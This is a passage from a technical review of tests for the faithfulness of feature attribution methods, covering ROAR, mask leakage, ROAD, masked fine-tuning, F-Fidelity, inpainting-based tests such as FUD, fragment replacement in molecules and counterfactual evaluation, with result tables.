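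Hase and colleagues raised this objection and added that ROAR evaluates explanations only across a whole dataset, so it can't assess an individual one. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024) pointed out the practical problem that, after retraining, the result no longer applies to the model people will use.

Shah and colleagues defended retraining by arguing that similar architectures tend to learn similar classifiers. Their results also held when they changed the architecture and settings used for retraining. Without retraining, the results were qualitatively similar but less consistent across architectures. This gives some reassurance about the data they used, but it doesn't resolve the watermark case, where the second network learns something different because ROAR has removed what the first one relied on.

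### Information in the shape of the mask

Retraining has another flaw. A network trained on masked images can learn from the masks themselves. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analysed this mask leakage with mutual information. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the amount, in bits, by which knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the masked image. The accuracy of a retrained network depends on $I(x';C)$, which splits into three terms:

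$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')$$

The first term is the information the remaining pixels give about the class when the mask is already known, and it is the only term the test should measure. The second is the information the mask alone gives about the class. The third is the information the mask would add about the class if the masked image were already known. If the mask can be recovered from the masked image, the third term is zero and does not offset any of the second.

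Rong and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that predicts whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution highlights the object, and ROAR blacks it out. If the two classes are equally common and the rest of the image is uninformative, the first term is 0 bits. But the position of the black patch reveals the class, so the middle term is 1 bit. The patch is visible, so the last term is 0. The total is 1 bit, which is enough for a retrained network to be right every time, so the attribution appears worthless. If the fill hid the patch perfectly, the last term would be 1 bit and the total would be 0, the correct value.

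The masks themselves can reveal much about an image's class. Rong and colleagues trained a network on masks alone, without any pixel values, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With masks from a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for a network trained on complete images. Another network identified almost perfectly which pixels had been replaced with a constant value.

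Their remedy, noisy linear interpolation, makes the mask harder to see. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j}=\tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours})+\tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

If some neighbours are also missing, their equations are linked, so the computer solves them together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise filled pixels by their exact fit to the formula.

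Switching from a constant fill to interpolation changed the ranking of the attribution methods. With a constant fill, the smoothed version of Integrated Gradients came last of four variants in high-first masking and first in low-first masking. Leakage would produce this pattern because it raises the retrained network's accuracy in both directions, which counts against a method in high-first masking and in its favour in low-first masking. With interpolation, the smoothed version came first in both. The table gives the rank correlations across all eight methods tested, where 1 means identical rankings.

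| Rankings compared | Constant fill | Noisy linear interpolation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-first and low-first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| High-first and low-first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, high-first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, low-first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Since retraining now made little difference, Rong and colleagues dropped it and called the resulting method ROAD, for "remove and debias". Testing one attribution method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

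Interpolation helps less with the black cat, because a missing pixel in the middle of the fur has black neighbours and the formula fills it with black again. The image looks less strange, but it still contains the evidence that masking was meant to remove.

### Blurring a map can improve its score

Tests that agree can still be wrong, because they may share a bias. Song and colleagues looked for such a bias using the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal can't add information about its source. If someone blurs an attribution map without using the model or the image, the blurred map can't contain more information about the model than the original did, so a better score after blurring isn't evidence that the map has become more informative.

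ROAR can give a better score to an attribution that contains no information about the model. In one example, two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, are independent coin flips, and the correct label is always $X_1$. Some models rely on $X_1$ and others on $X_2$, and a correct attribution gives the higher value to whichever feature the model uses. For a model that relies on $X_2$, ROAR removes $X_2$ and leaves $X_1$, so a retrained model can predict every label. A fixed attribution instead ranks $X_1$ first for every model. ROAR then always removes $X_1$, and the retrained model can only guess. The fixed attribution scores better because ROAR rewards a larger drop in accuracy.

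This is the simplest form of the watermark problem. ROAR gives a high score to attributions that find features that predict the label, whether or not the model used them.

Song and colleagues then blurred real attribution maps in two simple ways on three image datasets. Each method had 81 comparisons, covering nine kinds of map and three shares of removed pixels. The entries show how often the processed map had a better average score than the original.

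| Test | Taking the local maximum | Gaussian blur |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ROAR | 74 of 81 | 76 of 81 |
| ROAD | 76 of 81 | 78 of 81 |

These counts are weaker evidence of a flaw than they seem. Averaging noisy thermometer readings also discards information, but it can give a better estimate of the temperature. Blurring may likewise remove noise that distorted the pixel ranking. The theorem limits how much information a map contains, not how well a simple ranking extracts it.

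Comparing two random masks avoids this difficulty, because neither contains any information about the model. Song and colleagues removed half of each image in a set of photographs of 200 bird species, then retrained. Accuracy was 71.0 percent when they removed scattered random pixels, but 28.2 percent when they removed one random rectangle of the same area. Scattered holes leave fragments of every part of the bird, while a rectangle may remove the whole head. Under ROAR, the rectangle would score as a far better attribution, though the two masks are equally uninformative.

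Song and colleagues would keep ROAR and ROAD, but they recommend reporting how smooth each map is alongside its score. A random baseline made of patches would also be fairer, as with coarse maps.

### Training the model to expect masks

Another approach is to include masked inputs in the model's training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this part of its definition of faithfulness. Under this definition, an attribution must predict the effects of a valid intervention, and masking is valid if the model saw masked contexts during training.

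In 2021, Hase and colleagues added a randomly masked copy of every text to the training data, with the same label. Accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 points on average, while accuracy on masked texts rose by up to 22.9 points. After this training, it hardly mattered what replaced the masked features.

Training models on masked inputs also changed which explanation method scored better. Anchors is a method that searches for a few words that almost always secure the same prediction. On SNLI with ordinary models, it had a sufficiency score of 11.9 points, better than LIME's 20.0 because lower is better. With mask-trained models, LIME did better, scoring 27.1 to Anchors' 31.0.

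An even simpler method tried random selections of words and kept the best. Its sufficiency with ordinary models was −1.5, meaning they were slightly more confident when given only the selected words than when given the full text. With mask-trained models, it was 15.4. The −1.5 was easy to achieve because ordinary models can be extremely confident about strange inputs.

Madsen and colleagues extended the idea to any amount of masking. In masked fine-tuning, they leave half of each training batch intact. For each text in the other half, they pick a masking rate between 0 and 100 percent and mask that share of tokens at random. They found no loss of performance on unmasked text across 16 datasets. They also tested statistically whether the model's embeddings of masked test texts resembled those of randomly masked validation texts, and only the models with masked fine-tuning passed consistently.

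The test masks the most important tokens, recomputes the attribution on what is left, and repeats. Recomputing matters when a text contains the same clue twice, because the second copy may become important only after the first is masked. The score is the area between the resulting curve and the curve for random masking, as a percentage of the area for a theoretically ideal ranking. The table compares the test with an earlier version of ROAR that also recomputes the attributions, using a set of artificial reasoning questions.

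| Attribution method | With retraining | With masked fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 57.8% | 96.3% |
| Gradient times input | 48.1% | 92.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 42.0% | 98.3% |

Integrated Gradients moved from last place to a near tie for first, but on film reviews the order of these three methods stayed the same. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect because the underlying models differ.

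Methods that mask tokens generally scored as the most faithful. This is partly because the models now handle masks properly, but these methods also use the same operation as the test. One of them directly searches for the masking order with the best test score. The approach is also limited in practice, because developers who want to test the model they deploy must train it this way from the start. Someone who receives a finished model can only fine-tune a copy, so the objection about testing a different model applies again.

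Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, accepted the use of a copy but tried to prevent mask leakage. They fine-tuned it on random masks, whose shapes reveal nothing about the class, so one copy could serve for every attribution method. They also limited how much the test removes. If the explanation consists of the $s$ highest-ranked of $d$ features, the test removes a random selection of

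$$\min(\alpha s,\ \beta d)$$

features from it. Here $\alpha$ is the share of the explanation to remove, and $\beta$ is the largest share of the input that was masked in fine-tuning. With 1,000 features, an explanation of 400, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, the test would remove 100 features instead of 200.

Zheng and colleagues checked the method by adding increasing amounts of noise to Grad-CAM maps, which gave six versions with a known order of quality. They then asked whether each test recovered that order. The table shows the results for high-first masking, where −1 means the correct order and +1 means the exact reverse.

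| Test | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary masking | 0.81 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Random partial removal, no fine-tuning | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −0.60 | −1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM maps in almost exactly the reverse of the correct order, with the noisiest first. F-Fidelity's ranking was broadly correct but still contained errors. With low-first masking, all four tests recovered the correct order on both datasets, so the errors were limited to high-first masking.

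Noisier maps score better on ROAR here, whereas Song and colleagues found that smoother maps did. Mask leakage may explain this result, since a clean Grad-CAM mask shows where the object was and noise hides the outline. Song and colleagues also got inconclusive results when they blurred Grad-CAM maps, which are already smooth. A single correction for smoothness is therefore unlikely to fix ROAR for every method.

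### Keeping the top features instead of removing them

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) examines why ROAR had rated respected methods as worse than random. It traces the ratings to negative attributions. ROAR removes the features with the highest signed values, so it always keeps strongly negative features, many of which lie on the object itself.

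A part of a dog can have a negative attribution for "dog" because of the softmax. Suppose "dog" and "wolf" have equal scores before the ears add 1 to "dog" and 2 to "wolf". The score for "dog" rises, but its probability falls from 50 to 27 percent. ROAR would leave the ears in the picture, and a retrained network could use them to recognise the dog.

One solution is to rank features by absolute value. Cai and colleagues also propose keeping the highest-ranked features, removing the rest and retraining, so that higher accuracy indicates a better ranking. Another version starts from the original network and retrains only its final layer, which turns internal features into class scores. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, this was about 100 times faster than full retraining. It also answers the objection about different models better than Shah and colleagues did, because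 every earlier layer stays unchanged.

Cai and colleagues compared plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) and Integrated Gradients on three small image datasets. With 90 percent of the pixels removed, all three again scored worse than random under ROAR. Integrated Gradients came first on one dataset and last on another. When they kept the top features instead, Integrated Gradients came first on all three datasets, whether they retrained the whole network or only the final layer.

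Cai and colleagues count Integrated Gradients' win as a success for their test because theory had led them to expect it. But that agreement is weak evidence that the test works, and the test favors Integrated Gradients by filling masked features with the method's own baseline. Cai and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that an attribution only has meaning relative to its baseline and that a different fill would introduce bias. Rong and colleagues would object that a constant fill reveals the outline of the remaining features, which can raise accuracy when the top features are kept. Freezing the earlier layers limits how much a network can learn from that outline but may not stop it from learning.

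Results on ImageNet suggest the advantage isn't decisive. Cai and colleagues retrained the final layer twice, once on images with only the top features and once on images without them, and measured the area between the two accuracy curves. On a ResNet, Integrated Gradients scored 21.5 and SmoothGrad 9.6. On a Swin Transformer, Integrated Gradients scored 3.3, close to random, and SmoothGrad 14.4.

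Cai and colleagues suggest that opposing effects may cancel along the straight path that Integrated Gradients follows from the baseline to the input. For the function $(x_1-x_2)^2$, the two values stay equal along the path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, so both features get an attribution of zero even though changing either one alone would change the output. Adding noise to the points along the path breaks this symmetry, and a version of Integrated Gradients that does this scored about 30 on both networks.

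## Replacing masked features with plausible content

Constants and interpolation each give the model a single substitute for whatever the tester removed. Another approach is to ask what the model would output on average if the missing features took values that could plausibly occur alongside the ones that remain. Let $x_K$ be the features the tester keeps and $X_M$ the masked ones. The target is a conditional expectation:

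$$\bar f(x_K)=\mathbb{E}_{X_M\sim p(X_M\mid x_K)}\big[f(x_K,X_M)\big]$$

Here $p(X_M\mid x_K)$ is the distribution of the masked features among real inputs with the same kept features. Lundberg and Lee used the same average to define $v(S)$ for SHAP. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) proves that no other way of removing features is consistent with a given data distribution.

Suppose the tester masks the black cat's fur, and black and white cats are equally common. The cat's outline remains, so black fur and white fur are equally plausible fills. If the model's probability for "black cat" is 0.98 with black fur and 0.02 with white, the average over the two fills is 0.5, which is the right answer when the colour is unknown.

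Any single fill would give 0.98 or 0.02, so the tester needs to average the outputs over several fills. With $n$ independent fills, the standard error is $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the outputs, here 0.48. Sixteen fills reduce it to 0.12. One fill per image can be enough for an average over thousands of images, but it gives a poor estimate for any single image. Averaging the fills instead of the outputs doesn't work, because it produces a grey cat, for which the model could give any output.

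Nobody knows $p(X_M\mid x_K)$ for photographs, so testers sample from a generative model trained to fill gaps in images, known as an inpainter.

### Early work on images

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, used this expectation to compute attributions. Their method, FIDO, searches for a small region that keeps the class score high when an inpainter fills in the rest of the image. The maps were poor with fewer than four samples per step, which they attributed to high variance.

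Chang and colleagues also masked the highest-ranked pixels first in 1,533 ImageNet photographs, filling the gaps with generated content. FIDO maps made with the same inpainter as the test lowered the classifier's score by a given amount with the fewest pixels masked. They acknowledge that sharing the inpainter may have helped. However, FIDO maps made with a different generator, or simply with the average of nearby pixels, also beat those made with blur or random colours.

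Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, show how much blank fills can change a classifier's output. A classifier gave a photograph of a freight car a probability of 0.832 for the correct class. Covering part of the car with a grey patch lowered this to 0.391, and greying out pieces of the background, with the car still in view, lowered it to 0.003. Across 200 photographs, the classifier assigned about a fifth of the images with grey pieces to three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and a kind of mushroom. When the pieces were inpainted instead, its predictions were spread almost evenly over the classes.

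### FUD

Zhu and colleagues, who described the black cat problem, proposed a test called FUD, short for "faithfulness under the distribution". It fills the gaps with a diffusion model, a network that produces images by removing noise in many small steps. The procedure is a form of low-first masking:

1. Rank the pixels by attribution and choose a share of the lowest-ranked ones to mask.
2. Keep the other pixels and replace the masked ones with random noise.
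3. Let the diffusion model remove a little of the noise, then copy the kept pixels back from the original. Repeat this until the image is clean.
4. During the last 5 percent of the steps, also push the masked pixels in the direction that lowers the probability of the explained class.
5. Run the classifier on the finished image and record its confidence in that class.
6. Repeat with larger shares. Higher confidence is better, because it means the kept pixels were enough to support the prediction.

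If $x_t$ is the partly cleaned image and $y$ the explained class, the masked pixels in step 4 follow the direction

$$\nabla\log p(x_t)-\nabla\log P(y\mid x_t)$$

The first term makes the image more realistic and the second makes it look less like class $y$ to the classifier. Without the second term, the diffusion model might generate a new black cat on an empty sofa, and an attribution that had highlighted only the sofa would wrongly appear faithful. Zhu and colleagues add this term only late in denoising because a classifier's gradients are unreliable on noisy images.

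Experiments with FUD tested eleven attribution methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. FUD took about four seconds per image, while blanking pixels takes almost no time. On the ResNet, FUD's images were only slightly harder to detect as unusual than those made by ROAD's simple interpolation, with detection scores of 0.686 and 0.712, where 0.5 is chance. The gap was wider on the transformer, at 0.645 for FUD and 0.758 for ROAD.

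The model's confidence also fell more steadily with FUD. Kendall's $\tau$ is 1 if confidence drops at every masking step and about 0 if it has no trend. For Integrated Gradients on the ResNet, $\tau$ rose from 0.22 with ordinary insertion and deletion to 0.69 with FUD. A test that produces a smoother curve can still rank the attribution methods wrongly.

The ranking changed a great deal. The table shows the ranks of seven of the eleven methods, where 1 is best. BIG, AGI and GIG are relatives of Integrated Gradients, and LA and ISA are recent methods that Zhu helped develop.

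| Attribution method | FUD | Insertion | Deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BIG | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| AGI | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| GIG | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Plain gradient | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| LA | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| ISA | 10 | 1 | 10 |

Insertion is the closest comparison to FUD, since it also keeps the highest-ranked pixels. Yet their rankings of the eleven methods are essentially unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.02. Insertion and deletion also differ from each other (−0.05), so differing from them doesn't make FUD right. Zhu and colleagues trust FUD's order because its images are more realistic, and to their credit, it demotes two of their own methods. But they had no known correct order to compare it with, and the eleven methods don't include a random baseline.

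### Whether FUD's gradient term biases the score

Pushing the fill away from class $y$ changes the quantity that FUD measures. In the distribution that Zhu and colleagues derive, the weight of each fill is its ordinary probability divided by the classifier's probability for $y$. Call the latter $f$. The average output under these weights is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f\cdot 1/f]}{\mathbb{E}[1/f]}=\frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[1/f]}$$

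where the expectations run over ordinary plausible fills. This is the harmonic mean of the outputs, which is never higher than the ordinary mean and depends heavily on the lowest values.

Using the harmonic mean of the outputs instead of the ordinary mean can reverse the ranking of two attributions, even with a perfect generator. Suppose the pixels kept by one attribution allow two equally likely fills, with outputs of 0.9 and 0.1, while those kept by another always give an output of 0.4. The first attribution ranks higher by the ordinary mean (0.5 against 0.4) but lower by the harmonic mean (0.18 against 0.4).

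FUD only approximates this distribution, because the gradient acts so late. Diffusion models usually settle the layout of an image early and spend the last steps on fine detail. If the image already contains a second cat, the gradient may not be able to remove it, but it can still make tiny changes that lower the classifier's confidence without visibly changing the cat. Zhu and colleagues warn of such adversarial effects when they explain why FUD never keeps only the low-ranked pixels. The effects could also occur in the direction they do use, since the gradient can alter every masked pixel.

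If so, FUD would favour attributions that rank pixels by how sensitive the class score is to them, because these attributions keep the sensitive pixels fixed and leave only the insensitive ones for the gradient to change. The plain gradient attribution ranks pixels this way, and it rose from tenth place under insertion to fifth under FUD, though a single method is weak evidence.

To check the timing, Zhu and colleagues measured how well the classifier's confidence tracked the share of pixels kept. The relationship stayed flat until they switched on the gradient, then strengthened sharply. They take this as support for the 5 percent schedule. It also suggests that the gradient accounts for much of the result, although the same steps remove the last of the noise, which could have a similar effect.

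It isn't clear which classifier steered the diffusion model. The derivation takes the gradient from the model under test, but the experimental settings list a separate pretrained classifier. A separate classifier would make the fills less dependent on the model under test. Running FUD without the gradient, and again with the gradient of an unrelated classifier, would show how much the ranking depends on this choice.

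### Replacing fragments of molecules

Plausible content is easier to define in chemistry, because atoms can only bond in certain ways. *Enhancing Chemical Explainability Through Counterfactual Masking* (Janisiów, Kochańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studies graph neural networks, which predict a molecule's properties by passing information between bonded atoms. The usual test sets the features of the atoms rated important to zero. But those atoms and their bonds stay in the graph, so the network can still pass information through them and use the molecule's shape.

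Their alternative works as follows:

1. Use an attribution method to pick the most important atoms.
2. Delete these atoms and their bonds, and note where the deleted fragment was attached.
3. Generate several new fragments that fit the same attachment points.
4. Run the network on each completed molecule and compare the predictions with the original one.

They tried two generators. CReM uses only fragments that have occurred in the same atomic surroundings in a database of known compounds. DiffLinker is a diffusion model that places new atoms in the space between the remaining pieces, and sometimes produces molecules that can't exist.

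To measure how well each mask hides a fragment, the researchers took pairs of molecules with a common part and very different predicted solubility, then masked everything outside the common part. A perfect mask would make the two predictions equal. When the differing fragment had one attachment point, the predictions differed by an average of 2.81 before masking, 2.08 after zeroing and 1.68 with CReM.

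CReM hid more than zeroing did, but most of the difference remained. With the exact conditional expectation, the difference would be zero because both molecules keep the same part. The remaining difference could come from too few samples or from information about the deleted fragment that still reaches the generator. The averages also cover different pairs, because CReM produced valid molecules for only 88 percent of pairs, and only 53 percent when the fragment had several attachment points.

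Janisiów and colleagues then compared attribution methods on five datasets. Two cover inhibition of the liver enzymes CYP2D6 and CYP3A4, one covers blocking of the hERG heart channel, and the other two cover solubility and lipophilicity (a molecule's tendency to dissolve in fats). They trained 18 networks per dataset across six architectures. For each molecule, they masked the 10 percent of atoms that the attribution method rated as raising the prediction most and, separately, the 10 percent it rated as lowering it most. The consistency score is the percentage of masked molecules whose prediction moved the way the attribution implied, so chance is 50. Each cell shows the score with zeroing, then with CReM.

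| Attribution method | CYP2D6 | CYP3A4 | Lipophilicity | Solubility | hERG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 84 → 71 | 79 → 72 | 84 → 76 | 76 → 63 | 79 → 72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 76 → 52 | 84 → 56 | 81 → 61 | 77 → 68 | 70 → 54 |
| GNNExplainer | 62 → 60 | 58 → 59 | 55 → 57 | 56 → 52 | 56 → 58 |
| Plain gradient | 56 → 51 | 63 → 53 | 60 → 53 | 52 → 49 | 53 → 51 |

Grad-CAM still scores well when real fragments replace the masked features. Integrated Gradients scores much lower than it did with zeroing, and falls behind GNNExplainer, a method that learns a mask over the atoms, on three of the five datasets. If Integrated Gradients used its usual baseline of zero, the zeroing test measured almost the same thing as the method itself, which would explain its high scores on that test.

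The new order of GNNExplainer and Integrated Gradients is less certain. Each score averages 36 results (18 networks and two directions), and under CReM the standard deviations for these two methods are between 12 and 30 points. If the results were independent, the gap between the two would exceed two standard errors only on CYP2D6, where GNNExplainer led by 8 points, and on solubility, where Integrated Gradients led by 16. With DiffLinker, Integrated Gradients was slightly ahead on all five datasets. DiffLinker also brought every method close to chance, including Grad-CAM, which scored between 54 and 59. The choice of generator therefore mattered about as much as the choice of attribution method.

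The way the researchers selected molecules is also a problem. They discarded a generated molecule if the attribution method under test rated the new atoms as pushing the prediction in the same direction more strongly than the old ones. They wanted to keep only replacements that weakened the original influence. The random baseline stayed at about 50 percent, so the filter doesn't produce good scores by itself. But each method is tested on a different set of molecules, and if a method identifies strong replacements, the filter can remove cases that would have counted against that method. Grad-CAM's 71 percent on CYP2D6 is its success rate among the molecules that passed its own filter.

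### Restored and invented evidence

A generator may put back the evidence that the tester removed. When Zhu and colleagues masked half the pixels according to Integrated Gradients, the refilled images had a structural similarity of 0.948 to the originals, where 1 means identical. Integrated Gradients maps are often speckled, so most masked pixels have unmasked neighbours from which the generator can infer their values. Masking random pixels would leave the same kind of speckle and would probably keep the classifier's confidence high too. FUD's scores at such masking levels may therefore reflect how scattered a map is more than whether it found the right pixels.

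Masking whole objects helps, but the inpainting model can still put them back. In *Aligned Stable Inpainting*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trace this partly to remaining clues, such as a shadow, similar objects nearby or the shape of the mask. A dog-shaped mask, for example, can lead the model to paint another dog, so mask leakage affects the generator too. *Inpainting Insights* (2026), a version of LIME with inpainted fills, includes a setting that enlarges the masks. This could cover some shadows and blur the outline, but it would also remove features the attribution never selected.

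Agarwal and Nguyen cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs, filled the hole in four ways and ran a classifier on the results to measure how much evidence remained.

| Fill | Birds still classified correctly |
| --- | --- |
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

Inpainting removed more evidence than blur or grey. The remaining 8.9 percent accuracy may not come from repainted birds, since a lake is also a clue to a duck. Noise gave the lowest accuracy even though the bird's outline was still visible, so low accuracy alone doesn't show that a fill has removed the evidence cleanly.

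Even a perfect generator would restore some evidence, because the conditional expectation requires it. For the network that recognises horses only by the photographer's watermark, high-first masking with a faithful attribution removes the watermark. The generator then paints it back because the horse makes a watermark likely, and the score hardly changes. An unfaithful attribution that highlights the horse does well in low-first masking for the same reason. The fills are plausible, but the test measures what the kept features reveal about the missing ones as well as what the network uses. FUD's gradient term is meant to prevent this, which is the best argument for including it.

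Generators can also add content that doesn't belong in the image. Agarwal and Nguyen's inpainter removed birds convincingly, but when it was given only the bird and had to fill in the background, a task it had not learned, it filled the scene with feathers and beaks. Low-first masking requires the same task once only the object is left, so the same inpainter can be reliable for high-first masking and misleading for low-first. Zhu and colleagues' diffusion model is newer, but they also acknowledge that its fills can look unnatural when little of the image remains.

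In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) use the image generator Stable Diffusion to paint the classifier's second-choice class into the highest-ranked patches, and count a success if the classifier switches to that class. When they masked more than half the image, the generator often caused the switch by adding another object. Such a switch doesn't show whether the attribution had found the evidence for the original class, so they mask at most 50 percent of the image. They also lower the score if the new evidence lies outside both the repainted patches and the regions that already supported the second class.

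Cohen and colleagues' ranking of methods under inpainting also differs from the ranking under ordinary fills. On convolutional networks, SmoothGrad came first when they deleted or blurred pixels, while Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient-based method, came first with inpainting. They suspect that SmoothGrad's scattered maps had benefited from the strange images that scattered holes produce. The freight car example fits this explanation, but their test also averages each map over patches 16 pixels wide before masking. This erases fine detail and suits coarse maps like Grad-CAM's, so it may account for some of SmoothGrad's fall.

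A generator's biases can affect the score even when the filled image looks natural. Wang and colleagues found that widely used inpainters shift the brightness and colour of the filled area, leaving faint seams that a classifier might respond to. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) guards against such effects by repeating the test with a different inpainter. Another safeguard is a random baseline that uses the same generator and masks of the same size and shape, so that the seams and the objects the generator tends to insert affect both scores alike.

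## Using attributions to build inputs that change the answer

In a masking test, the tester chooses which features to change and measures how much the model's output moves. The reverse test measures how much of the input has to change before the model gives a different answer. The tester uses the attribution to choose where to edit. If the attribution identified the features the model relied on, small edits should be enough.

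Write $\hat y(x)$ for the class the model predicts, and let $k^*$ be the smallest number of top-ranked features that can change it:

$$k^*=\min\{k:\ \hat y(x')\neq \hat y(x)\ \text{for some } x' \text{ that differs from } x \text{ only in the top } k \text{ features}\}$$

A lower $k^*$ is better. For the invented loan applicant, a ranking that puts the missed payment or the high debt first has $k^*=1$, because clearing either one gets the loan approved. A ranking that starts with long employment has $k^*=2$.

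With three yes-or-no features, the tester can try every edit. A text or photograph has too many possible edits for that, so the tester has to search, and failing to find an edit that changes the answer doesn't prove that none exists. A measured $k^*$ is therefore an upper bound, and it depends on the search as well as the attribution.

### Validity and proximity

In *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2021) begin by pointing out that a deletion test can fail a correct explanation. Suppose two film reviews are identical except that one ends in "good" and the other in "bad", and a model calls the first positive and the second negative because of that word. Deleting the last word makes the reviews identical, so the model must give both the same answer. Its answer therefore changes for only one review, and the test passes that review's explanation and fails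 the other, though both are correct. Swapping the two words changes both answers, so both explanations pass.

Their score combines two quantities, averaged over $N$ inputs. Validity is the share of inputs whose answer changed, and proximity is the average distance between the original $x_i$ and the edited input $x_i'$:

$$\text{validity}=\frac1N\sum_i \mathbb 1[\hat y(x_i)\neq\hat y(x_i')],\qquad \text{proximity}=\frac1N\sum_i \mathrm{dist}(x_i,x_i'),\qquad C=\frac{\text{validity}}{\text{proximity}}$$

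Proximity is a distance, so lower is better. A high $C$ means that small edits often changed the model's answer. If the tester can see the model's probabilities, a "soft" version of $C$ replaces validity with the average drop in the predicted class's probability.

For features with a fixed list of values, the search tries every combination of values for the selected features and stops at the first one that changes the answer. For continuous inputs, and for words represented by embeddings, that would take too long. The search then starts from random vectors $w_j'$ in place of the selected features' vectors $w_j$ and uses gradient descent to minimise

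$$\sum_j\lVert w_j-w_j'\rVert^2+\alpha\,p(\hat y(x)\mid x')$$

The first term keeps the new vectors near the old ones, the second makes the original answer less likely, and $\alpha$ sets the balance.

Ge and colleagues tried this on logistic regression, a model simple enough that its weights show which features matter. They ranked six sources of explanations, including a random selection and the model's own weights, by how many of the important features each recovered. The table shows how many of the 15 pairs of sources each test put in the wrong order.

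| Test | Income records | Film reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfactual score $C$ | 0 | 1 |
| Comprehensiveness, with deletion | 2 | 2 |
| Share of answers changed by deletion | 4 | 3 |

The counterfactual score came closest to the correct order, but it beat comprehensiveness by only two pairs on one dataset and one pair on the other.

On the income records, distance made no difference to the label-only version of the score, because each explanation named one feature and swapping one category for another always gives a distance of $\sqrt2$ in the coding used. Only validity could distinguish the methods, and exhaustive search probably biases validity, because it has 39 chances to change the answer when a feature has 40 possible values but only one when a feature has two.

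The film reviews had the opposite problem, because gradient descent changed the answer for 87 percent of reviews even when the words were chosen at random, compared with 92 percent when Anchors chose them. Nearly all of the difference between the methods was in proximity, which was 0.157 for random words and 0.109 for Anchors. The objective also doesn't require an optimised vector to match a real word, so some of these edits may not correspond to any review that a person could write.

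### A protocol for language models

In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) build counterfactual inputs with real words. They study autoregressive language models, which predict each token from the ones before it and, unlike BERT, aren't trained to handle gaps in a text. Their protocol has five steps.

1. Run the model on a text and note its predicted label and the runner-up.
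2. Compute how much each token favours the predicted label over the runner-up.
3. Mask the top 10 percent of tokens.
4. Give the masked text and the runner-up label to a second language model, the editor, which writes a complete text to fit that label.
5. Run the first model on the new text. If its answer hasn't changed, mask another 10 percent and repeat, up to 50 percent.

The score is the average share of tokens masked, and a text whose answer never changes counts as 50 percent. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh randomly masked 5 to 50 percent of the tokens in ordinary texts and trained the editor to restore the full text, given the correct label. At test time they give it the other label. An inpainter, by contrast, usually fills a gap without aiming at any particular answer.

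The experiments tested two versions of Gemma-2b, a small model from Google, one fine-tuned for each task and the other an off-the-shelf version trained to follow instructions. They used three editors (GPT-J-6B and two sizes of Pythia) and 200 texts from each of three datasets. The table shows results for sentences from film reviews, with the smaller Pythia as editor. Erasure zeroes one token at a time and records the change in output, while KernelSHAP estimates SHAP values by sampling.

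| Attribution method | Fine-tuned: tokens masked | Fine-tuned: answers changed | Off-the-shelf: tokens masked | Off-the-shelf: answers changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient norm | 33.5% | 67.5% | 41.4% | 34.5% |
| Erasure | 35.5% | 56.5% | 40.8% | 29.5% |
| Gradient times input | 40.5% | 32.0% | 42.9% | 27.0% |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1% | 22.0% | 43.6% | 28.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7% | 18.5% | 44.7% | 23.5% |
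| Random | 44.6% | 22.5% | 44.8% | 21.0% |

For the fine-tuned model, the gradient norm and erasure clearly beat random selection, while KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients did not. The differences were smaller for the off-the-shelf model. KernelSHAP changed the answer 7 points more often than random selection, but with 200 texts that lead is only about 1.6 standard errors. On news articles, no method consistently beat random selection for the off-the-shelf model.

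Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's results are not enough to conclude that SHAP and Integrated Gradients are unfaithful. They computed Integrated Gradients with only five steps along the path, which is a rough approximation. For both methods, they also rescaled the attributions for the two labels to the same length before subtracting them, which discards how strongly the text supported each label.

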